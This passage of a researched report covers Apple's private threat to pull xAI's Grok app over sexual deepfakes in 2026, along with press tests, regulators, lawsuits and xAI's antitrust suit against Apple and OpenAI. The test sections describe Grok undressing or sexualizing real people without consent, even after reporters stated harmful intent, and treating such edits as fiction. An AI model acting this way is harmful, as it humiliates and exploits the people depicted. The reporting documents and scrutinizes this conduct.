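It is more convincing if it means that removal can produce clumsy fixes. Tumblr's ban angered many people who had used the site to express their sexuality, according to the BBC, and gave them two weeks to save their work. A company rushing to return to the store may prohibit far more than Apple wanted. Grok's equivalent would have been to stop editing photos of people altogether. Ordinary users would have lost a popular feature, but many of the women whose photos strangers had altered would have welcomed the change.

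Another argument for a threat is that removal would have left Grok's website running. A commenter on MacRumors asked whether Apple would also have to pull Safari, its web browser, from the App Store. Copies of the app already on phones would have kept working too, as MacRumors (2025) reported of ICEBlock after its removal. A threat that persuaded xAI to make the model behind both the app and the website stricter would also have protected people from abuse on the website.

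Another commenter answered that Apple claims to curate its store but has never claimed to curate the web. Apple would reject an app for a pornographic website even though anyone can open the site in Safari. The commenter therefore considered the website irrelevant, because Apple is responsible for what it distributes and promotes. This commenter is persuasive about Apple's duty but does not dispute that a threat might have protected more people. Whether it did depends on whether xAI changed the model or only the iPhone app, and neither company has said.

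MacDailyNews also warned that aggressive removals would concentrate power among a few gatekeepers. But threatening to remove an app relies on the same power. ICEBlock's developer could at least go to court over a public removal. When Apple makes demands in private, outsiders can't object that it is asking for too much or too little.

There are ordinary reasons for secrecy while a case is open. Apple sends its complaints to developers through a secure portal, and it did so even with Parler. The Parler warning became public because the conservative magazine The Federalist reported it and people associated with Parler shared it. A developer may also deserve a chance to answer before Apple accuses it publicly. Meyer (2018) reported in *Apple Pulled the Tumblr App Without Explanation* that CNET thought the initial silence in Tumblr's case was probably due to necessary coordination. None of these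 reasons required Apple to stay silent once it had approved Grok. By 30 January it was ready to describe the outcome in a letter to three senators, and it could have published that letter the same day.

### What the secrecy cost

AppleInsider complained that Apple had not said exactly what changed in Grok before it approved the app. A woman who found a new sexual deepfake of herself in February could not know that Apple had recently judged the app to be in breach, or what it had asked xAI to prevent. She could not tell whether xAI had broken a promise to Apple or Apple had never asked for one.

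One answer is that people could judge Grok by its output, as researchers and reporters did throughout January. Publishing the details of a filter might help people get around it, but Apple could have described the standard without them, for example by saying whether Grok was supposed to refuse every request to undress a real person. MacDailyNews defended Apple's approach but also wanted clear policies on what AI models are allowed to generate.

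In January, Nick Heer of the blog Pixel Envy, quoted by Six Colors, called it "a bad idea to rely on private corporations" to do the work of regulators and law enforcement. The April disclosure strengthened his case by showing that Apple had reached a finding, demanded a remedy and closed the matter before anyone outside knew it had started. Ofcom and the European Commission, by contrast, announced their investigations, so the public could follow them. AppleInsider thought such episodes made it more likely that governments would force App Review to operate as a separate body.

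Heer's argument is hard to act on in the short term. Dan Moren agreed with it in Six Colors, but added that the Trump administration had weakened its regulators and had once employed Musk. Apple could act within days, and its rules covered the standalone app, which Ofcom said it could not investigate for creating illegal images. Those are good reasons for Apple to act while governments catch up, but not for it to do so in secret.

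Other developers could learn little from either. AppleInsider noted that Apple's guidelines are not always easy to interpret, and guessed that Grok had passed because it now had some moderation, where previously it had almost none. A public removal might not have taught them more. Apple's removal of Tumblr was public, but when the app returned in 2018, Engadget (2018) found it unclear whether Apple had insisted on the app's ban on adult content or would have accepted less.

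An explanation helps other developers, and Apple gave a fairly good one for Parler. Its letter to Lee and Buck, available on Lee's Senate website, cites the two rules that Parler broke, summarizes the offending posts, and gives the deadline and the reason for removal. Apple wrote both that letter and the Grok letter in answer to questions from Congress, so it could presumably have made the Grok letter just as specific and let the senators publish it.

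Apple also had public options short of permanent removal. In a passage quoted by MacTech, the senators had asked "at the very least" for temporary removal pending a full investigation. Manton Reece proposed the milder step of dropping the apps from the store's charts. He objected that such lists leave Apple's app recommendations to an algorithm. Either step would have shown users that Apple saw a serious problem, but would probably also have drawn Apple into the public quarrel with Musk that it seems to have wanted to avoid.

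Several MacRumors readers thought the threat made Apple look weak. One mocked it as a "strongly worded memo", and another wrote that Apple should have followed through because people could still make such pictures. They worry that developers will stop taking Apple's warnings seriously if those who only partly comply face no consequences. Facebook's record partly supports this. Apple relented after Facebook made promises that its own documents later showed it was failing to keep, and there is no sign that Apple renewed the threat.

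However, Apple had shown with Parler that it would remove a well-known app a day after warning it, and few developers would risk their business on the assumption that Apple would treat them like Facebook. Secrecy may even have protected Apple's reputation for firmness, because other companies could not see how much xAI had to do to stay in the store. That protection ended in April, when any large developer could read that Apple had accepted a version it called only "substantially improved".

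## What Grok produced after Apple approved it, February to December 2026

Grok continued to produce sexual deepfakes after Apple approved the app, though far fewer appeared in public than in early January. Journalists kept finding new ones, and by December three American states had sued over the images. Most of this evidence comes from X or Grok's website, so only part of it directly concerns the app that Apple had called "substantially improved".

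The exact day Apple approved Grok is unknown, so a test from the last week of January could have used a version Apple had rejected or the one it accepted. Either way, the pictures came from the same servers.

### Tests around the time of the approval

On Monday 26 January, CBS News asked Grok to put one of the network's reporters, who had consented, in a transparent bikini. CBS News reported in *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* that both the free Grok app and the tool for verified users on X did so. The network tested Grok from Britain and then through connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States, and Grok complied each time. Twelve days earlier, X had promised to block such pictures wherever they were illegal.

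CBS News did not say whether it used an iPhone, but its test is one of the few published tests of the standalone app. If Apple had already approved Grok by then, the approved app would undress a stranger in an ordinary photo. Otherwise, xAI had at most four days to fix the problem before Apple told the senators how much Grok had improved.

Grok's replies to the testers stated that it did not know who was in the photo or whether that person had consented, and that it treated the edit as fiction for that reason. Grok's accounts of its own behavior are unreliable, as its January apologies showed, but an image model cannot in fact check consent. To prevent sexual deepfakes, a developer has to make its model refuse such edits for every photo of a real person, including users' photos of themselves. X had announced a rule like that on 14 January, but only for Grok's public account.

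Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, published on 3 February, describes a larger test. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and Britain, gave Grok photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up a story for each photo, telling Grok it showed a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not consented.

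In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 cases, or 82 percent. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Those 17 cases closely match Apple's rule 1.1.1, which covers content likely to humiliate a targeted individual. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced none, so Apple's narrower rule on pornography might not have applied.

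In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases, or 67 percent. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything, and with so few requests the drop could be due to chance. The two rounds were about eleven days apart. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) puts the gap at five days, but Reuters was counting from its first request for comment. Apple was probably demanding changes to Grok for much of those eleven days. If those changes had reached xAI's servers by 28 January, they made only a modest difference to requests like these.

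Reuters wrote that its reporters used "the Grok chatbot", which could mean the app, the website or the Grok tab in X. Reuters contrasted the chatbot with Grok's public account on X, which had become much quieter.

The 24 requests that failed are weak evidence of working safeguards, because Grok described only seven of them as inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, returned an error message or produced an image of someone else, and Reuters could not always establish why.

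Reuters also tried the same or nearly the same requests on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused all of them. These results show that AI companies could readily make their models refuse such requests, but they don't refute the argument Tim Sweeney of Epic Games made in January that Grok shouldn't be singled out because every major AI goes wrong at times.

The Verge's test is the most likely of these to have followed Apple's approval. In it, the Grok app and other versions of Grok edited photos of a male reporter to show him in bikinis and fetish gear. Engadget's account of the test mentions that Indonesia had already lifted its ban on Grok, so it dates from 1 February or later. The reporter may have made some of the pictures before 30 January, and xAI may have tightened Grok for photos of women first. But Apple's rules don't distinguish between humiliating a man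 and humiliating a woman, so it is hard to see how an app that made such pictures complied with them.

### Far fewer images on X by April

NBC News published a review of Grok's images on 14 April, the day it revealed Apple's letter. Over about a month, its reporters had documented dozens of sexualized images that Grok had made of people without their consent. People had posted the images publicly on X, according to NewsX. 9to5Mac reported that the number of such images had fallen significantly since January, but that some users were still getting Grok to put women in more revealing clothing, such as towels and sports bras.

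NBC News counted only what it found, so the true total may have been much larger. Nobody seems to have repeated the January studies that sampled Grok's whole output on X. Still, there was a real decline from 2 January, when Reuters took just ten minutes to find 21 requests that Grok had fully complied with.

These results are consistent with Apple's statement that the X app had "substantially resolved its violations", which did not rule out some continuing abuse. They are weak evidence about the Grok app, because pictures there stay private unless users share them. NewsX also mentioned Grok Imagine, so users may have made some of the pictures in the Grok app or on the website and posted them on X. The decline may also be partly due to xAI restricting Grok Imagine to paying subscribers a few days into the month that NBC News reviewed.

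In January, X promised technical measures against edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Its April statement in response was narrower, stressing that users were forbidden to make explicit deepfakes without consent or use its tools "to undress real people", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

NBC News's examples showed that Grok was not doing what X had promised in January. Turning a photo of a woman in ordinary clothes into a picture of her in a sports bra is the kind of edit that X had said it was preventing. Such a picture may not be explicit, so X could maintain that some of the examples fell outside its April prohibition.

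### Explicit material on Grok's website in June

In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of links to material that users had made public on Grok's website. It found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of real women who had not consented, according to IBTimes UK. Most of the women were celebrities, and one was the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some items were obviously animated and others were photorealistic, and some showed full nudity and sexual acts. The material was far more explicit than the examples reported from NBC News's review.

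The website does not show when users made each item, so some of this material could predate Apple's approval, though links to some of it appeared on X only days before WIRED published. It is also unclear whether users made the items in a browser or in the Grok app, both of which use Grok Imagine. Social Media Today's claim that people could still make deepfake nudes "of pretty much anyone" goes beyond this evidence.

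WIRED also tried some of the requests on other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude refused them. Gemini, which had refused everything in the Reuters test, rejected one and complied with another. Grok was still the most permissive of the group. Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit deepfakes for nearly a decade, told WIRED that xAI had made some changes but had not brought Grok "up to the standard of the other mainstream tools".

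Other researchers told WIRED that xAI's filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people since January. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums had been complaining about tighter moderation. Their complaints are fairly good evidence that the filters were having an effect, because these users were trying hard to get such images.

Monitoring was apparently the weaker safeguard. In April X had listed continuous monitoring of public usage among its safeguards, but WIRED's examples were on public pages of xAI's own site, and the company seems to have acted on them only after a journalist asked. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the items soon disappeared from Grok's website, and X took down links to them for breaking its rules.

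Apple doesn't control Grok's website, but some of what WIRED found there would be a problem in any iPhone app, including explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. xAI's policies partly allow such videos. Musk has said that Grok should permit "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", and xAI warns in its terms of service that Grok may generate "sexual situations". Apple's rule against overtly sexual material applies whether or not the person is real. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the approved app could make similar videos, and no outlet appears to have published a comparable test of Grok between June and early December.

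### What regulators have found

On 11 June, the day WIRED's article came out, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced that xAI had broken the country's privacy law for private companies. The commissioner found that xAI had launched the tool without "appropriate safeguards from the outset". xAI replied that it had since made technical changes to stop users from altering clothing in photos and was making more checks for such images on social media. But the commissioner wrote that the companies "have not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards".

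xAI could not satisfy an official investigator that its changes worked. The safeguards may have worked better than xAI could show, but this failure weakens the case for relying on Apple's judgment. Apple had accepted the changes more than four months earlier without publishing any test results.

European regulators have been slower, and several of their cases do not cover the Grok app. A spokesperson told CBS News that the European Commission's investigation excludes the standalone app because the EU's Digital Services Act regulates only designated platforms. Ofcom's investigation of X has a similar gap.

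Privacy law may reach further. Ireland's Data Protection Commission told X on 16 February that it was opening an inquiry under the EU's privacy rules, according to Associated Press' *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (2026). Among other things, it is examining whether X considered people's privacy when it designed the feature. Britain's data protection regulator had opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February. On the same day, French investigators searched X's Paris offices in a criminal inquiry that began over other matters and grew to include sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not attend.

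The EU, Ofcom and Irish investigations are probably still open. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), an Associated Press review of the affair published on 23 November, mentions that foreign governments had launched or widened investigations but reports no results.

### The lawsuits

SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok, according to IBTimes UK. It also warned them that Grok's more permissive modes carried "heightened risks", including nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. SpaceX evidently still considered the problem unsolved a month after X's April statement. The warning is not an admission of fault, though, because companies list many remote risks in documents for investors.

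The main suits over the images are these:

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Court | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | 15 January | New York state court | Explicit images of her continued after she objected |
| Women and girls, in a class action | 23 January | Federal court in California | xAI knew of the danger and did not add safeguards |
| Three Tennessee teenagers | 16 March | Federal court in California | A user turned their photos into CSAM with Grok |
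| City of Baltimore | 24 March | Baltimore Circuit Court | xAI promoted Grok as safe |
| Jess Asato, a British MP | 3 June | UK court | Misuse of private information through fake sexualized images of her |
| Virginia | 23 November | State court in Richmond | The companies misled consumers about safeguards |
| Oregon | 23 November | Multnomah County Circuit Court | The companies misrepresented Grok's safety and hid known risks |
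| New Mexico | 1 December | State court in Santa Fe | Grok made sexual images of real children in the state |

The main dispute in most of these cases is over who made the images. St. Clair's lawyers wrote that Grok itself "uses AI to undress, humiliate, and sexually exploit victims" (Delouya and Gold, *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, CNN). xAI blames the users. In November it said that people had made such material by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Some of the people whom NBC News and WIRED found later in the year may have done that, but it was unnecessary in January. AI Forensics found then that plain requests worked, and Grok complied with Reuters reporters who had told it that they meant harm.

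The earlier suits mostly concern the period before Apple's approval. The class-action plaintiffs accuse xAI of choosing to "capitalize" on demand for humiliating images despite knowing the danger to women and girls, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Baltimore objects that xAI marketed Grok as a safe assistant for everyday use, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026). The city is seeking civil penalties and a court order under its consumer protection law.

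The law firm Lieff Cabraser has summarized a complaint, apparently the Tennessee teenagers', in which the plaintiffs allege that xAI licenses Grok's model to third parties. If so, other apps could be producing similar pictures with the same model, and stricter limits in the Grok app would not necessarily affect them. Apple would have to find and review each of those apps separately.

Virginia's suit is the most relevant to the app. The state argues that X's January statements about its new restrictions were misleading because people could still make sexual deepfakes in the standalone app and on the website, as Rankin reported. It also accuses the companies of failing to act promptly when users openly shared ways around Grok's limits. The state says xAI's published instructions for Grok included "assume good intent" and few restrictions on sexual content. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each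 willful violation of its consumer protection law.

Oregon gives more detail on the missing safeguards, which Silverman lists as adequate testing before release, filters on requests and on finished images, independent expert evaluation, and effective monitoring of how users got around restrictions. The state also cites later tests in which Grok still made sexualized images. However, both states rely heavily on investigative journalism, according to Rankin, so their claims about what Grok could do after January may not be independent of the press tests.

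None of the published press tests covered sexual images of children, which would have been illegal to make. Oregon cites related figures from the CyberTipline, the American system through which companies report suspected child exploitation. X and xAI together submitted 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, a rise of 88 percent. The rise is consistent with Oregon's account but doesn't prove it, because the reports include material that did not come from Grok, and a company that looks harder will report more.

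Oregon alleges that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted from 2025 onward were initially usable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. If that is right, xAI was detecting a lot of suspicious material but doing little to help the authorities pursue it. Its assurance in November that it notifies law enforcement about such users would then be less reassuring than it sounds.

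xAI also said in November that it screens every request before Grok makes an image and checks every image afterward. Oregon alleges that it lacked adequate filters of both kinds. The two claims are compatible if xAI added or strengthened the filters after January, and the company did say that it had tightened its protections "earlier this year". But in the statement that Silverman quotes it gave no dates and no figures for how often the filters fail, so a court will probably have to establish both.

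New Mexico's suit is the newest of the three state suits and the only one to name Musk personally. The state alleges that Grok made "dozens" of pornographic and sexualized images of adults and children in New Mexico without their consent, according to the complaint as quoted in MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). It also accuses the companies of ignoring repeated warnings from employees, testers and users that Grok was prone to making such material. The state is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation of its unfair practices law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026).

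Bot Mutiny notes that the state's announcement did not give the dates of those warnings. The dates of the images matter more for Apple, because if users made any of them in the Grok app after January, New Mexico has evidence about the approved app that does not depend on journalists' tests.

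## xAI's antitrust lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI

Musk accused Apple of running the App Store unfairly five months before Apple warned xAI about sexual deepfakes. On the night of 11 August 2025, he wrote on X that Apple was making it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to top the store's rankings. He called this an "unequivocal antitrust violation" and promised "immediate legal action" (quoted in a court brief by OpenAI, 2026). X users replied that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had briefly held the top spot earlier that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Apple and OpenAI over alleged anticompetitive practices* (2025). DeepSeek's ranking disproved Musk's claim as worded, though Apple could still have been favoring ChatGPT without keeping every rival from the top spot.

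Apple answered in a statement, quoted by MacTech (2026), that the App Store is "designed to be fair and free of bias" and features thousands of apps through charts, automated recommendations and lists that experts choose by objective criteria. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by asking Musk to sign an affidavit that he had never had X's algorithm changed to hurt his competitors or help his own companies, and wrote "i will apologize if so", according to the news site HODL FM. Altman's reply did not address how Apple ranks apps, so it embarrassed Musk more than it helped Apple.

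### The complaint

X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI on 25 August 2025 in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. Fortune (2025) described the 61-page complaint as following through on Musk's threat, but it went well beyond rankings. It mainly targeted a deal, announced in June 2024, to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. According to a summary in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), the plaintiffs called the deal exclusive and said it made ChatGPT "the only generative AI chatbot integrated into the iPhone". iPhone owners could still download Grok, but they had to choose and open it, whereas Apple offered them ChatGPT inside features they already used.

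The plaintiffs accused the two defendants of working together to monopolize both the smartphone market and the market for AI chatbots. They say the deal protects both companies. OpenAI gains iPhone users and their questions, which the plaintiffs say Grok needs as training data. Good chatbots work on any phone and could make the iPhone less important, so Apple, they argue, is better off if only OpenAI succeeds.

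The App Store claims support this larger theory. The plaintiffs complained that Apple left X and Grok out of the store's "Must Have" section. Apple's editors choose that list, so DeepSeek's success in the download charts does not rebut the complaint. The plaintiffs also alleged that Apple had dragged out its reviews of Grok updates. According to Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk’s suit over AI competition*, a Reuters report, xAI argued that without the OpenAI deal Apple would have no reason to avoid featuring X and Grok more prominently. That inference is weak by itself, since an editor might pass over an app for its quality or content.

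X and xAI asked the court to stop the alleged scheme and award them billions of dollars. American antitrust law triples a winning plaintiff's damages, so Apple and OpenAI faced a serious risk even if they thought the case was weak.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

A monopoly is legal in the United States if a company earned it with a better product. X and xAI have to show that a dominant company gained or kept its position by shutting rivals out, or that two companies made an agreement that unreasonably restricted competition. They also have to persuade the court that the markets they describe are realistic. If people readily use a search engine instead of a chatbot, for example, OpenAI's share of the true market is smaller than the complaint implies.

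Exclusive contracts are common and often lawful. Courts consider how many customers the contract prevents rivals from reaching, and for how long. Here the dispute is over whether Grok lost a realistic chance to compete or only a convenient position on the iPhone. The plaintiffs must also show that the restriction caused their losses, since they cannot recover money they lost only because people preferred ChatGPT.

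The same tests apply to the App Store claims. Ranking Grok unfairly or reviewing it slowly would break antitrust law only if it helped Apple or OpenAI monopolize a market or restrain competition in one, which is much harder to prove than that Apple treated Grok badly.

### The defenses and the first ruling

On 30 September 2025, Apple and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Apple's lawyers called the claims "speculation on top of speculation", according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025). They wrote that the agreement with OpenAI was "expressly not exclusive" and that Apple's plans to work with other chatbots were public knowledge. The legal news service MLex (2025) also summarized an argument that the law does not require Apple to partner with every chatbot company at the same time.

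The non-exclusive wording helps Apple, but companies can still treat a non-exclusive deal as exclusive in practice. More than a year after the announcement, ChatGPT was still the only chatbot built into the iPhone. But Google's Sundar Pichai had spoken publicly in 2025 about talks with Apple, which makes it harder to argue that Apple had promised OpenAI to exclude its competitors.

OpenAI accused Musk of "lawfare" and said he was trying to give a business grievance "a legal patina". According to MLex's summary, OpenAI's motion argued that iPhone users can freely use all of ChatGPT's competitors and that the integration covers only certain features on certain iPhones. OpenAI therefore considered X Corp.'s claimed losses speculative. Free access is a good answer to any claim that Apple had blocked Grok, but a weaker one to the claim that ChatGPT gains an advantage from being built into the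 phone that no download can match.

Federal judge Mark Pittman had already refused to move the case out of Texas. He told the companies that if they liked litigating in Fort Worth, they ought to move their headquarters there, according to Law360's list of its reports on the case, *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. On 13 November he denied both motions to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reported that he gave no explanation and ordered both sides to file further arguments. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, he cautioned that his order was not a judgment on the merits and that he would consider disputed facts later. A judge deciding such a motion generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling allowed Musk's companies to look for evidence but did not mean they had proved their claims.

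### Disputes over evidence

By late January 2026, when the case was not yet five months old, it had more than 135 docket entries and, in the court's words, "countless discovery disputes". Discovery is the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. These were some of the main disputes:

| What was in dispute | Who wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's source code | X and xAI | Refused on 22 January 2026 |
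| A remedy for xAI's allegedly deleted messages | OpenAI | No ruling reported |
| A search of Tim Cook's files | X | Refused on 13 May, though X could have the files of Apple's head of software searched |
| Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts | The defense | Allowed; Pittman upheld the decision by early June |
| Documents from companies in Singapore | xAI | Singapore refused |

X and xAI said they needed OpenAI's source code to establish whether Apple could have built Grok into the iPhone. Magistrate judge Hal Ray, who was handling evidence disputes for Pittman, ruled that the code was not relevant and that, even if it were, the plaintiffs had not tried to get the information in a less intrusive way. OpenAI had offered not to argue that its source code made integrating Grok infeasible, but the plaintiffs declined. X and xAI also wanted to search the records of Jan Leike, a former OpenAI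 executive, but 9to5Mac reported that the decision on that request cited his "lack of involvement" in the Apple project.

On 2 February, three days after Apple wrote to the senators, OpenAI made the more serious accusation that xAI was systematically destroying evidence by having employees use Signal and XChat, which can delete messages automatically. Its main witness, xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025, stated under oath that he and Musk had discussed business only on those apps and that Musk set their messages to disappear within a week. OpenAI also complained that the plaintiffs had handed over no internal documents except a few corporate policies.

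The witness had since joined OpenAI, so the accusation calls for caution, but it has some independent support. In 2022 a Delaware judge hearing Twitter's suit to make Musk complete his purchase of the company concluded that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete. In the email ruling, which also went against Musk's companies, the judge saw reason to believe that Musk had conducted X or xAI business through his accounts at other companies, according to *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails* (Mealey's, 2026). MacTech (2026), which openly regards the suit as ridiculous, reported that Pittman also refused to pause the decision.

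Each side accused the other of obstruction. In April, X said OpenAI had "persistently evaded" its requests for documents. Brewer (2026) reported in *Apple, OpenAI Say X Is Refusing To Allow Some Depositions* that Apple and OpenAI told the court in May that X was refusing to schedule the required number of sworn employee interviews.

### The settlement with Apple

On 14 September 2026, X and xAI (then using the name SpaceXAI) asked Pittman to dismiss their claims against Apple, and he did so the same day. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so they cannot bring the same claims again (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). In the filing, the plaintiffs said only that they had "resolved" their claims against Apple. The terms are secret, so nobody outside the companies knows whether Apple paid or changed anything in return. The claims against OpenAI continued.

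Apple had itself sued OpenAI on 10 July for allegedly stealing trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts", according to Zimmermann's *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (2026). Apple may have had less interest after that in defending the partnership alongside OpenAI, but nothing public connects the two events. The approaching trial is at least as likely a reason to settle. MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025) reported that Pittman had put the case on a four-week trial schedule beginning on 19 October.

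The day after the dismissal, OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that the terms might undermine the case against OpenAI (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). Pittman ordered SpaceXAI and Apple to give him a copy to read privately (Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). The court then ruled that OpenAI could not see the settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining claims (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

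That September ruling is the latest reported step in the case. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the October trial went ahead, and there is no known verdict on the claims against OpenAI.

Because Apple settled, no court has decided whether it unlawfully favored ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) pointed out in The Next Web article *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that the European Union's Digital Markets Act could apply to this kind of favoritism. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services the European Commission can regulate, but the Commission has never designated one.

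### How the removal threat bears on the case

While Apple was rejecting versions of Grok in January 2026, it was also defending itself against xAI's lawsuit. Ray heard the source code dispute on 21 January and ruled the next day. Apple told the senators on 30 January that it had approved Grok. The warning probably came in the second half of the month, so the two companies may have been exchanging court papers and App Review messages in the same week.

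It is not known whether either side has raised the deepfake rejections in court. Law360's headlines on the case from October 2025 to May 2026 do not mention them, but headlines leave out most of a filing, and the parties kept some of their papers confidential. X and xAI, for example, marked their first answers about disappearing messages for outside lawyers only. The rejections happened after the plaintiffs filed their complaint, so the plaintiffs would normally have needed the court's permission to add a claim about them.

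Ray's order suggests that such a claim might have struggled. He wrote that the plaintiffs' exclusion from integration with the iPhone "sets the boundaries of relevant discovery in this case". But his order concerned source code, and the complaint included App Store conduct, so a judge could have been more receptive to evidence about Apple's reviews.

If Apple had removed Grok, xAI could have told a jury that it had accused Apple of delaying Grok's updates to protect ChatGPT, and that within months Apple had blocked more updates and then removed the app. The jury might well have seen that as punishment for suing. Removal would also have let xAI claim larger losses and shown how much power Apple has over a rival to its partner's product.

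But suing a store's owner under antitrust law does not exempt a company from the store's rules. In 2020, after Epic Games broke Apple's payment rules, Apple removed its game Fortnite and threatened to cut off Epic's access to the tools it needed to maintain Unreal Engine, software that many other developers use. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to make Apple restore Fortnite, since Epic could solve that problem by obeying the rules, but she temporarily barred Apple from acting against Unreal Engine. By that reasoning, Apple could have removed the Grok app fairly safely for Grok's own violations, but also removing the X app after finding that X had largely fixed its problems would have been much riskier.

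Apple had good evidence that its reason was genuine. Its rules on offensive content predated the scandal, and researchers and reporters had independently found the images. X Corp. was the first-named plaintiff, yet Apple was largely satisfied with the X app. A company seeking revenge would probably have been harder on both X and Grok. xAI could have replied that Apple had a special motive to single out Grok, because Grok is the product that competes with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT refused the kind of requests that Grok mostly granted in Reuters' test, so Apple had a reason to treat Grok and ChatGPT differently other than favoring its partner.

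The January rejections make it harder for xAI to suggest that a delayed Grok update must reflect Apple's interest in ChatGPT. Apple says xAI made further changes after the warning, and xAI would have had less to change if the objection had been a pretext. The rankings claim also looked weaker in January, when Grok ranked so high in the App Store charts that Apple's critics complained about it. The rejections do not settle the older claim about delayed updates, because they came later and cannot show why Apple took as long as it did over any update before August 2025.

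In its motion to dismiss, filed before the scandal, Apple objected that the plaintiffs wanted it to partner with every chatbot "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations". By January, Grok's sexual deepfakes supported that objection by giving Apple an obvious safety reason not to build Grok into the iPhone. The deepfakes could not have influenced Apple's choice of OpenAI in 2024, but they could matter to damages. X and xAI would have to show what they lost by being kept out, and Apple could argue that it would have refused or dropped Grok anyway. Apple's approval of the Grok app would have weakened that argument, though accepting an app in a store is a much smaller commitment than building it into a phone.

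### Did the lawsuit influence Apple?

Apple has not said publicly whether or how the lawsuit affected its decisions, so any account of its motives is inference. Nick Heer guessed that Apple's lawyers were urging caution, and Apple's actions are consistent with that. It gave xAI repeated chances to fix the app and never committed to removing it, which is the kind of record a lawyer preparing for a retaliation claim would have wanted.

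Apple usually warns developers first, as it did with Facebook in 2019, and this practice is enough to explain why Grok stayed in the store. The lawsuit may have made Apple more careful about its wording or more patient after the first rejection, but it did not stop Apple from threatening to remove Grok.

xAI had its own reasons not to bring the matter up. If it had told the court that the rejections were unfair, Apple could have answered with the images, and xAI might have had to hand over internal documents about Grok's safeguards. Those documents would have interested the women and girls who were suing xAI over the images. The companies were already alert to the risk that evidence would travel: in December 2025 they had agreed to take future disputes over using the Texas evidence in a separate California suit against OpenAI to a Texas judge. This too is inference, but it fits xAI's silence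 about Apple's warning both in January and after April.

Internal messages could show whether xAI or Apple connected the lawsuit with the deepfakes. Some of xAI's messages may no longer exist if employees kept up the habits that the former finance chief described, although xAI had a duty to preserve anything relevant to its lawsuit. The senators had addressed their letter to Tim Cook, but the court declined to order a search of his files. Apple's remaining records are less likely to come out in the case now that Apple is no longer part of it. The settlement might cover how Apple reviews Grok in future, but neither company has said so.

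## Apple's rules on nudify apps after Grok, January to December 2026

Grok was one of many apps in the App Store that could undress people in photos. The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published on 27 January 2026, identified 47 such apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. Apple told the senators about Grok three days later. For the rest of the year, researchers, campaigners and officials pressed Apple about nudify apps in general, with Grok as one example.

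### The first count

The Tech Transparency Project is part of Campaign for Accountability, an American nonprofit watchdog. Its researchers searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and also tried apps from a list provided by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-made pictures of women who do not exist and used only free features. The count covers 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores.

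Not all of these were strictly nudify apps. The researchers included apps that could put a woman in a bikini or put her face on a nude body. They apparently also included a few whose relevant features cost money, which they judged by the templates on the apps' home screens. Several developers said they had never meant their apps to undress anyone. One in Poland admitted the fault and said he had already strengthened the filters in his Android version, but that the iPhone version needed more work. Such apps resembled Grok, which also had ordinary uses and filters that were too weak.

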